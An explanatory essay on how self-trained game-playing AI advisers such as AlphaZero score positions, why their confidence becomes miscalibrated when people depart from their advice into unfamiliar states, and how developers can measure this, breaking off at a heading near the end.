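# When people depart from the advice of self-trained AI systems: unfamiliar states and unreliable confidence scores

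## Background: self-play, human decisions and calibrated confidence

A Go player consults a computer program that learned the game only by playing against copies of itself. The program recommends a move in the lower left corner and estimates the chance of winning at 80%. The player doesn't see the point of that move and plays on the right side instead. When the player asks for advice again one turn later, the program has to score a position that its recommended move would have avoided, and that may look like few of the positions in its practice games. It still gives a number, say 74%. Anyone who uses such a program needs to know whether the 80% was reliable and whether the 74% is as reliable as the 80%.

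In self-play, a system learns from games or episodes played by copies of itself. The trained system is an adviser when it recommends actions and a person decides what to do. A deviation is a step at which the person takes a different action from the one recommended, and adherence is the probability that a person follows a given recommendation. Board games give the clearest examples because their rules are exact and every game ends in a result. The same arrangement occurs when a doctor orders tests on a program's advice, or when a language-model agent (an AI system that works through text and software tools) proposes the next step of a job.

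### States, actions and values

A state is the situation at one decision point. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a chess state consists of the current position, possibly some earlier positions, and facts that the board does not show, such as whether each side may still castle. An action is a legal move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For the first move of a game, a policy might put 50% on advancing the king's pawn two squares, 40% on advancing the queen's pawn two squares, and spread the last 10% over the other eighteen moves.

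A value function is a learned estimate of the expected final result from a state. The result depends on how both sides go on playing, so every value presupposes a continuation policy, meaning the policy that is supposed to make all the remaining decisions. With s for the state and z for the final result, the quantity to estimate is

V(s) = E[ z | s, continuation policy ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the game might go. Suppose two strong programs play on from one Go position 1,000 times and Black wins 800 of the games. Black's chance is 80%. Hand the same position to two beginners and Black may win only 550 times in 1,000. Then 55% is just as correct, for a different continuation policy.

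### One cycle of self-play training

The best-known self-play method is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind applied to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a state and returns a probability p for every move and a value v for the expected result. The network starts with random parameters, so it plays its first games very badly.

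Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current state. The simulations favour moves that have had few visits so far, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high values. When a simulation reaches a new state, the network evaluates it and the program averages that value into the moves that led there. The program then converts the number of visits to each candidate move into search probabilities, π, and picks its move from these. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

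Every position in the game is now a training example with two targets, the search probabilities and the final result. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the predicted result gets further from the actual one, the second grows as the network's move probabilities get further from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Training for chess took 44 million games. The network improves because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports Elo ratings of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the network with search. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points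 above an opponent is expected to win three games in four.

All the training positions come from games between near-identical players, although developers do add variety. For example, McGrath and colleagues added random noise to the move probabilities during training and sampled the first thirty moves of each game in proportion to how strongly the search favoured them. To save computing time, they also let a side resign in 80% of games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so only the other 20% supplied positions from beyond that point. A system's support is the set of states that its training data cover well enough to learn from, and a state that is rare or absent in the data is out-of-distribution. How far skill extends beyond the support varies, but there is no reason to expect it to extend far. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play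 Go well, even though the same algorithm masters both.

### What "without human feedback" means

A self-trained system learns without human input about how to do the task. This excludes demonstrations, which are records of people at work for the system to copy; corrections, where a person overrules the system's choice during training; and preference ratings, where people judge which of two outputs is better. The original AlphaGo was not self-trained, because it learned first from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random play (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Master was not self-trained either, because it drew on human games and hand-designed features, although it ran nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero.

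Self-trained systems can still be given a good deal of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero had the exact rules, a simulator that applied them during search, and a reward at the end of each game. Its designers also shaped the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board, scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and counted overly long chess games as draws. A system can learn a great deal from the rules alone. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, with no body of human games to learn from.

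A self-trained system can also learn from recorded outcomes. Outside games, these often take the place of rules. For example, a diagnostic program can practise on old patient files, deciding for itself which test result to uncover next and receiving a reward when its conclusion matches the recorded diagnosis. The line between self-training and learning from human decisions is less clear here than in Go, because the files contain only the tests that doctors chose to order.

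### Three different numbers called confidence

A confidence score is any number the system gives as its chance of being right or succeeding. At least three different quantities are called confidence scores, and a user interface may not make clear which one it shows.

One kind of confidence score is the predicted chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero's value output estimates this chance, since its games of Go end in a win or a loss. AlphaZero's output is an expected result between −1 and +1, which can't be converted to a chance of winning without knowing how likely a draw is. For example, a value of 0.6 fits both a position with 80% wins and 20% losses and one with 60% wins and 40% draws. Software that rescales both to "80%" is displaying an expected score, with a draw counted as half a win.

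Another confidence score is the action probability, the share that the network or the search gives to the recommended move. It compares moves with each other and does not predict the result. A forced recapture can get 99% in a lost position, while two equally good winning moves get about 50% each. The figure also depends on a setting called the temperature, τ. AlphaGo Zero made its search probabilities proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is a move's visit count. If one move has 600 visits and its only rival has 200, the same search gives the first move 75% at τ = 1 and 90% at τ = 0.5.

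A language model can also state its confidence as part of the text it generates, in words ("fairly sure") or figures. Whether this stated confidence matches the model's real success rate depends on how developers trained the model.

Each of these needs its own check. A predicted chance of winning can be checked against the results of games. An action probability could be checked against whether the move was the best one available, and stated confidence against whether the claim is true. A test that compares action probabilities with games won will find a mismatch that means very little.

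### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. For an adviser, the condition is

P( success | score = p ) = p, for every p

A reliability diagram is the usual way to check calibration. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its frequency of success on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence the worse fault because it gives a false sense of security. The same system can be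 overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

Take ten positions that an adviser scored before people played them out:

| Score | Cases | Won | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

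ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × | frequency − average confidence |

In this example, the weighted average gap is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.10. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.20.

The Brier score is calculated case by case, without bins. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) dealt with weather forecasts. The score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of a win and x is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better. The three wins at 80% contribute 0.04 each and the two losses 0.64 each; the two wins at 40% contribute 0.36 each and the three losses 0.16 each. The total is 2.60 over ten cases, so the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 an adviser would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

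That looks odd, since the scores did separate better positions from worse ones. The explanation is that the Brier score measures overall quality and not calibration alone, as Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, stress. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the overall win rate, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different win rates. Both groups' win rates are 0.1 from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, because half the forecasts are off by 0.2. The score is therefore 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.26. If every "80%" were relabeled "60%", the miscalibration term would be zero and the score would fall to 0.24, which is better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%.

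An adviser also gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance is q and the adviser reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Valdenegro-Toro points out that accuracy lacks this property because it depends only on which outcome got the highest probability. A forecast of 51% therefore counts the same as one of 99%.

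Ten cases are far too few to judge whether an adviser is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gave an 80% chance of winning each of five games, three or fewer would be won about 26% of the time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of about 0.104 for nine toy image classifications sorted into five bins. With ten bins, the same nine cases give about 0.18. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of cases and the binning rule.

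In a game without draws, the first term of AlphaZero's training loss, (z − v)², is four times the squared error in the Brier score. Self-play training therefore pushes the predicted chance of winning towards calibration, but only across the positions and continuations that occur in self-play. When a person departs from the system's advice, the game can move outside that range, where the prediction may be poorly calibrated.

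### Accurate but miscalibrated, and the reverse

Even on familiar data, training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibrated scores. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had learned from labelled pictures, with no self-play and no human users. An old five-layer network was less accurate, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident, even though its training loss was also a proper scoring rule. In a related run, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training when the test loss was rising, which means the network picked the right label more often while its probabilities got worse. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, found some newer families of image classifiers to be both highly accurate and well calibrated.

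A model can be well calibrated and still perform poorly. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it can't distinguish the cats from the other pictures. Similarly, an adviser that assigned the overall win rate to every position would have zero ECE but wouldn't help anyone choose a move. A weak adviser can also be calibrated if it predicts that it will win 30% of its games and does.

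The AlphaGo Zero experiments also showed that a stronger player can be worse at forecasting results. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on expert human games. The self-play version beat it within the first 24 hours of training, but the network trained on human games was better at predicting who had won games between human professionals. Those games were already finished, and nobody in them was taking advice. The predictions were scored by squared error, which on its own cannot separate miscalibration from poor resolution.

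## Work out what the confidence score claims

By 2018, Go players were arguing about what the win rates shown by Go programs meant. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a Go forum thread, Spight doubted that they were the win rates of anything known and did not trust them for games between humans. Another player replied that AlphaGo Zero's win rate estimates the share of games it would win against itself from that position, which is the definition that follows from its training method.

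Even under this definition, the score can mislead an advised person in two ways. It may be correct for the program's own play but wrong for the person, who will make some of the remaining decisions. Call this a continuation mismatch. The score may also be wrong about the program's own play, because training included few states like the current one. Call this an estimation error. The total error is the sum of the two:

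v(s) − V_eff(s) = [ v(s) − V_self(s) ] + [ V_self(s) − V_eff(s) ]

Here v(s) is the displayed score, V_self(s) is the true chance of success if the program makes all the remaining decisions, and V_eff(s) is the true chance when the person makes them with the program's advice. The first bracket is the estimation error, and the second is the continuation mismatch. The two can cancel each other out. If the score is 10 points below V_self(s) and the users' decisions lower the true chance of success by 10 points, the score will look calibrated until users start following the advice more or less often.

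A developer with a simulator can measure V_self without any people by having the program play both sides from the same state many times. Measuring V_eff requires records of what people did or a model of how they decide.

### The effective policy

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a person who takes advice only some of the time as following a mixture of two policies:

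π_eff(a | s) = θ π_adv(a | s) + (1 − θ) π_own(a | s)

θ is adherence, π_adv is the adviser's policy, and π_own is what the person would do without advice. V_eff is the expected result when π_eff makes the decisions on the person's side. A self-play score assumes that θ is 1.

Adherence (θ) in this formula is lower than the rate at which people's actions match the advice, because someone who ignores the advice will still sometimes choose the recommended action. If an unaided person would choose it half the time, adherence of 0.6 produces a match in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of cases. Using the share of matching actions in a log as the estimate of θ therefore makes it too high.

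Adherence can be low in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven decision tool 71% of the time, which cut profitability by 5.8%. That tool was not a self-play system, but the result is a reason not to assume that θ is close to 1.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the formula gives the right expected return if people decide afresh at each step whether to follow the advice, independently of what they did before. They leave open the case where a level of adherence is chosen at random and then persists. The difference matters when several replies in a row have to be right. Suppose two replies are needed, the advice is always correct, adherence averages 0.6, and an unaided person finds each reply half the time. If everyone decides afresh each time, both replies are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If 60% of people always follow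 the advice and 40% never do, the figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%.

It is tempting to think that a mixture of two decent policies must do at least as well as the worse one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small mathematical counterexample, with no trained system and no human participants. The person's usual route earns a return of 0.50. The adviser's route earns 0.55 and is the best one available, provided that the person follows it throughout. However, it leads through a state that the person would never enter alone, much as a doctor might start a new treatment without experience of prescribing it. The person's habit in that state is costly. When each step counts half as much as the one before, the return is

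0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At adherence 0.5 this comes to about 0.28, far below either policy alone, and the advice is better than no advice only when adherence exceeds 0.95. Partial adherence helps in a variant where the person's habit in the unfamiliar state is better than the adviser's choice. There, adherence of 0.5 yields about 0.78, more than either policy alone. So the continuation mismatch can make the score too high or too low, although it usually makes it too high when the adviser is much the stronger player.

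### A two-move example

Suppose an adviser has to choose between two moves. Move A wins 90% of the time if the player's next reply is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The adviser always finds the right reply, and a person playing alone finds it half the time. Move B wins 70% of the time whatever the reply.

In self-play the right reply always follows, so A scores 0.90 and the adviser recommends it. For a person with adherence θ, the chance of the right reply is θ + (1 − θ)/2, and the value of A is

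V_eff(A) = 0.30 + 0.60 × (1 + θ)/2 = 0.60 + 0.30θ

At adherence θ, this is 0.60 + 0.30θ, which gives 0.78 at adherence 0.6 and 0.60 at adherence 0. B is the better move when this value is below 0.70, which happens at any adherence below 1/3. The 0.90 is exactly right for the adviser's own play, so a larger network or more self-play would not change it.

A participant in Spight's thread made the same point about Go, saying that moves that are good for strong amateurs may be too risky for weak ones. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in chess, where players often play an engine's suggestion and then find that they can't follow it up.

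Hamade and colleagues then tested this in full games of chess, using programs in place of people. Each team had two members, and a coin flip before every move decided which one played, so θ was in effect 0.5. The weak member of both teams was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The strong member of one team was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero trained by self-play. The strong member of the other was a program that looked two moves ahead, considered every combination of who might make those moves, and chose the move with the best average chance of winning.

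That program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66.5% against Leela's. Its own moves lost slightly more than Leela's, 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move against 1.16, but its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Some of the gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which would not help a person facing a strong opponent. Even so, the experiment shows that a stronger player can be a worse partner over entire games, not just in a constructed example.

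### Adding an estimation error

Now suppose the person plays A and then gives the wrong reply. The true chance of winning is 0.30, even if the adviser makes every decision from here on. The adviser never gives that reply in its own play, so the network was trained on few such states and outputs 0.55.

The person now sees a slight advantage in a position that is probably lost. The error also affects the choice between A and B one step earlier. A careful developer might try to remove the continuation mismatch by calculating the value of A from how often the user actually follows the advice. That calculation needs a value for the state after the wrong reply, and the only one available is the network's 0.55.

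| Adherence | True value of A | Value of A calculated with 0.55 | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The calculated value of A is above 0.70 at every level of adherence, so the corrected adviser would still recommend A to people who would do better with B. Correcting for adherence works only if the values assigned to the states people create are accurate.

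### Good moves beside wrong values in AlphaZero

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to list every legal state and work out its true value. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, used this to check AlphaZero's value output directly. They trained it on 500,000 games of self-play, and it quickly learned to play optimally, but its values were badly wrong in about 4% of states. In those states the squared error was above 3, when the maximum possible on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1 is 4. An error that large means a confident prediction of a loss in a won position, or of a win in a lost one. In some of these states the policy output picked the winning move while the value output predicted defeat.

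Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment and trace it to AlphaZero's loss function, which has no term that makes the policy and value outputs agree. A system can also play well even if its values are wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) points out that a value function with the same error everywhere would still rank the moves perfectly.

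To measure the misalignment, Grupen and colleagues convert the values of the positions one move ahead into move probabilities and calculate how far the search's probabilities diverge from them. This measure is hard to interpret in absolute terms. With seven legal moves, one winning and six losing, the divergence is about 0.59 even when every value is correct and the search is certain of the winning move, because their conversion can't turn values between −1 and +1 into very lopsided probabilities. AlphaZero's average of 0.98 on a set of difficult Connect Four states is therefore less striking, and the comparison with true values is better evidence.

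The value errors were largest in states that rarely or never came up in training. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal states, the large errors almost disappeared, which suggests that poor coverage had caused them. But the misalignment did not shrink, so accurate values alone do not make the two outputs consistent.

They also had AlphaZero play 100,000 games of Connect Four against itself, using its own lowest-rated move every time to force it off its usual path, and collected the 52,768 endgame states in which the squared error exceeded 1. This count does not give an error rate for ordinary users, because few people would play that badly throughout a game and the total number of endgame states is not given. It does show that a program can play Connect Four well and still give inaccurate scores to tens of thousands of states that bad moves can lead to.

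**How search hides the errors.** Suppose the value output is −0.9 in a position where one move wins immediately. The policy output gives that move a high probability, so the search tries it early. Because the move ends the game, the search scores it as exactly +1 from the rules, without using the network's estimate. The search keeps returning to the move, and the program plays it. The −0.9 had no influence on the choice, so someone who sees only the moves won't notice the error, though it is visible to a user who sees the raw value output.

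In a chess example from *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela's network alone misjudges a position with a forced mate in two, although search finds the mate in less than a millisecond. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that covers the tic-tac-toe experiment, adds that search keeps the policy network from learning a general rule for choosing moves. AlphaZero needs search to reduce the number of positions it must explore, and the network then learns little about the positions left out.

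Search corrects the displayed score only where it can reach the end of the game. Earlier on, it averages the network's estimates, including their errors. Spight compared two analyses of one Go game by the same program, one with about twice as much search as the other. The win rates differed by at least three percentage points in 11 of 137 positions. The differences also tended to keep the same sign from one move to the next, as they would if some lasting feature of the position had caused errors in the network's estimates. One game is weak evidence, but anyone who has the program can easily repeat the check.

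Boige and colleagues found more evidence that search makes up for weak values. They compared AlphaZero with a simpler self-play method that learns only a value function, by looking one move ahead. They checked both methods' values against perfect solvers in Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex. AlphaZero's values were less accurate than the simpler method's at every search budget tested, yet in Connect Four it played slightly better. AlphaZero's search made fewer mistakes when it used the simpler method's values.

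Part of this gap may come from a difference in what the two values measure rather than from estimation error. A solver's value assumes perfect play by both sides, whereas AlphaZero learns from the results of its own imperfect and deliberately varied games. A player may win 60% of those games from a position that would be a draw with perfect play. The simpler method tries to estimate the perfect-play value directly, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. This difference does not explain the worst tic-tac-toe errors, where AlphaZero predicted a loss even though a winning move was available.

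The score can be less reliable in simple positions than in complicated ones, as Neumann and Gros (2024) found for Connect Four in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They ranked states by how often self-play visited them, and frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the thousandth most common state appeared about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A solver needed much less time to work out the values of the rarer states, but AlphaZero's errors on them were larger. Bigger networks had smaller errors, though the general pattern remained. A deviation can therefore lead to a position that looks simple to the person but has a less accurate score than the complicated one before it.

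### Deviations by an opponent and by the advised person

The effect of an unexpected move depends on whether an opponent or a teammate makes it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the AI chooses a branch where it expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the AI expects 8 because it assumes its human teammate will choose well, but the teammate makes a mistake and both get 1.

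An advised Go player is the adviser's teammate, even though Go is a competitive game. The opponent's mistakes raise the true chance of winning above the self-play score, and the advised player's own mistakes lower it. When two amateurs of equal strength play each other, both make mistakes, and the true chances will usually be closer to even than the program's figures. For example, a score of 80% for the player who is ahead will usually be too high. Older Go programs accidentally gave figures closer to 50% because they estimated win rates by playing out games with much weaker moves, as a participant in Spight's thread explained.

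These directions hold only while the estimates are sound. An opponent's odd move can lead to a state that the network scores inaccurately, and some opponents have beaten strong Go programs by deliberately seeking such states. Medicine and most office work have no opponent whose mistakes could offset the user's, so the user's deviations count in full. This is much like the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where Carroll and colleagues found that self-play systems did much worse with human partners than with copies of themselves.

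### The zero-sum guarantee and its limits

There is a respectable argument that self-play systems need not worry about unfamiliar humans. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for our expected result when we play policy π and the opponent plays σ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π*, σ*) such that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If the opponent switches from σ* to some other σ, the opponent gains nothing. In a zero-sum game, that means we lose nothing:

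u(π*, σ) ≥ u(π*, σ*) for every σ

Equilibrium play therefore guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that if neither side starts with an advantage, a player using this strategy will not lose on average. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why programs that never played a human in training can still beat human experts.

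For a deployed adviser, the argument's main weakness is that it lets only σ change. An advised person who deviates replaces π* with π_eff, and the inequality no longer applies. In the two-move example, the value of A falls from 0.90 to 0.60 even though the opponent's behaviour doesn't change. An equilibrium policy also may not act sensibly after its own side's mistakes. It never makes those mistakes, so what it would do after them doesn't affect whether it is an equilibrium from the start of the game. Yet those are the states a person is in when they have just departed from the advice and ask for more.

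The guarantee is also a minimum, not a forecast. A position worth 60% against a perfect opponent might be worth 85% against a weak one, in which case a displayed 60% would be badly underconfident.

Training reaches equilibrium only approximately, if at all. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players can see everything, as in chess. But real training runs are finite and use imperfect networks. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four with a perfect solver's. The moves matched in 78.5% of positions from AlphaZero's own games, and all 60 games contained mistakes. In positions reached by random moves, the match fell to 58.9%. The second figure comes from only 56 positions, and the solver prefers faster wins,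 so some of the mismatches may not have changed the outcome. Still, one would expect a drop in states that self-play rarely reaches.

Hidden information makes it harder for self-play to reach an equilibrium. In poker or rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium requires players to mix their actions at random. If a program's current policy leans towards rock, its next version learns to favour paper, the one after that scissors, and so on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that simple self-play with a single network circles around such an equilibrium without settling on it. The average of the policies over time converges, but the latest policy, which a developer would normally deploy, does not.

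With more than two players, even a perfectly computed equilibrium gives no such protection. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game with an equilibrium in which two players attack each other, so a third can safely relax. If both attackers turn on the third player, that player loses heavily, and the attackers lose nothing by switching. Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee, and programs based on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. But the paper also mentions a self-play program for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, that did well against copies of itself and poorly against human-like players.

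Cooperation removes the guarantee even with two players. In MacQueen and Wright's simplest example, both players choose *a* or *b*, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. One system learns in self-play always to choose *a*, and another learns always to choose *b*. Each gets a perfect score with its own copies, and together they get nothing. MacQueen and Wright define a policy's vulnerability as the most that its result can fall below the training result when the other players change:

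vulnerability = u(π, σ_training) − min over σ of u(π, σ)

The vulnerability is zero at an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but in the matching game it is 1, the entire reward. More training would not help, because each system already plays perfectly by the standard of its own training. According to the Diplomacy paper, self-play alone also gives no guarantee of cooperating well with people, even with unlimited computing power and memory.

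## Measure how far people take the system and whether its confidence holds

The size of these errors depends on who uses the system, so a developer has to measure them with the intended users or similar people. The test compares confidence scores with outcomes, as a reliability diagram does, but separately for states at different distances from those the system reaches in its own play. The hardest parts are collecting the right data and working out what a gap between scores and outcomes means.

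### Decide whose play the outcomes reflect

Game outcomes can test a score only under the continuation policy that produced them. If users finish their games with the adviser's help, the results reflect V_eff at those users' adherence. If they switch the adviser off halfway, the results partly reflect their unaided play. If the program takes over and plays both sides to the end, the results reflect V_self. A score of 75% can match the results under one of these policies but not the others, so the developer should write down the continuation policy before looking at the results.

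The definition of calibration that van der Laan and Kallus (2025) give in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* names the policy explicitly. A value function v is calibrated for a policy π if

v(s) = E_π[ r + γ v(s′) | v(s) ]

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. In a game with only a final result and no discounting, this means that among all states scored 75%, the average score one step later should also be 75%. If it is 71% when users make the next decision, some of the scores are wrong for those users, and the developer can see this before the games end. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because the later score comes from the same value function and may share its errors. Van der Laan and Kallus call the condition a minimal requirement, and they note that calibration has had little study for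 long-range value predictions.

### Record each decision

For each decision, the developer should log the state, the recommended action, the action taken, the score and eventually the outcome. The log should also include the user, the system version, the amount of search and whether the user saw the advice. The logged score should be the one the user saw, because the same network may give a different score with more search.

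A player can deviate from the system's advice without choosing a worse move, because two Go moves can be equally good. Logging the system's scores for both the action taken and the recommended one helps to separate these deviations from blunders. An opponent's surprising moves can also lead to unfamiliar states, so they need a separate count.

### Measure how familiar each state is

The number of deviations is only a rough guide to how familiar a state is, because after one odd move a game may return to a common position or reach an entirely new one. The developer can measure familiarity more directly with state counts, density estimates or disagreement between models.

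In tic-tac-toe, one can count how often each state came up in training. In larger problems, many states never recur exactly, so it makes more sense to count their parts. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program that picks teams of five characters, called heroes, in the online game Heroes of the Storm. Of the human teams held back for testing, 37% did not appear in the training data, so the paper counts how often each trio of heroes on a team had played together in training and takes the smallest count as the team's familiarity.

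**Density** measures how many training states lie near the new one, for example by the distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. It can miss a new kind of position if the network represents that position almost identically to a familiar one. Segan and colleagues used a related measure that needs no network. For each pair of heroes, they computed log[ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ], which is low when the two appear together less often than their separate popularity would predict.

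**Disagreement.** A developer can train several models and measure how much their scores differ. Segan and colleagues trained 20, varying the design, the data and the inputs. Compared with human teams, the typical variance among the models' predictions was 1.4 times as high for the program's teams and 3.8 times as high for deliberately absurd ones. However, models that share a flaw will give similar scores. Four networks that learned from the same faulty statistics gave nearly identical, overconfident predictions.

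Evaluators should fix cut-offs before anyone looks at the outcomes, since otherwise it's easy to find one that makes the system look good or bad. The same measures can trigger warnings while a person is deciding, but a measure is worth using that way only if it has predicted errors in the log.

### An example with 1,000 episodes

Suppose 1,000 users each complete one episode with an adviser's help. The developer picks one scored state at random from each episode and groups the states by how often the user had deviated from the advice by then. The outcomes come from the users continuing to play with advice.

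| Deviations so far | Episodes | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One | 150 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Two or more | 50 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The adviser's confidence score is 13 points too high after one deviation and 29 points too high after two or more. The score does fall after a deviation, but only by 5 points, while the success rate drops by 17 points or more. The pooled score in the bottom row is only about four points too high because it mostly reflects people who followed the advice. Many developers who looked only at that row would accept that level of overconfidence.

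The standard error of a success rate p from n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the smallest group this is √(0.46 × 0.54/50), or about 0.07, so a 95% interval for its success rate runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.60, well below 0.75. It is less certain that the gap is larger after a second deviation than after the first, because the difference between 0.29 and 0.13 is only about two standard errors. To reduce the smallest group's standard error to 0.03, the developer would need about 276 such cases, or about 5,500 episodes if these cases remain 5% of the total.

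The groups with more deviations also contain more late states, because users have had more chances to deviate by then. In a 2020 Go forum thread, *Has anyone done human/bot winrate correlation 'experiments'?*, one player guessed that an 85% score would be more reliable at move 200 than at move 50, because fewer chances to go wrong remain. Another replied that 85% at move 200 may be a lead of only half a point. Nobody in the thread had data on this. The developer can account for timing by comparing groups at the same stage of the episode, if there are enough cases.

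### People deviate for reasons

A tired player may ignore the advice and then play the rest of the game badly. A doctor may overrule a program because the patient looks sicker than the records suggest. In both cases, success will be lower after deviations even if the deviations did no harm. An expert may also overrule the program because of information unavailable to it, and do better than the score predicts.

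A developer can measure how often these users succeed when the screen shows 75% after one deviation without knowing why they deviated. In the example, they succeed 62% of the time. Their reasons matter when the developer wants to know whether the deviation caused the gap between the score and the success rate, whether the score would have been right had the user followed the advice, or whether other users would show the same gap.

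Research on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how misleading the comparison can be. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) compared the doses a learned policy recommended with those doctors gave. Mortality was low when the two agreed and generally rose as they moved apart, which the paper presented as a sign that the policy was valid. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) drew the same kind of plot for a similar policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. All three plots had the same shape, and for one of the two treatments the results were indistinguishable.

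This is because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were far smaller than the largest doses given, so the gap between the recommended and actual dose mainly measured how much treatment the patient had received. Both policies had learned from hospital records, and no doctor saw their advice.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two dosing policies on records of intensive-care stays, again without giving doctors live advice. Mortality was higher where doctors' doses agreed with a policy trained only to reduce pain (correlation 0.12), and lower where they agreed with a policy trained to reduce both pain and deaths (−0.32). The difference came from how the two policies responded to patients with many other illnesses. Such patients are more likely to die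 whatever the dose, so neither correlation shows what would happen if doctors followed the advice.

### Reweight the people who followed the advice

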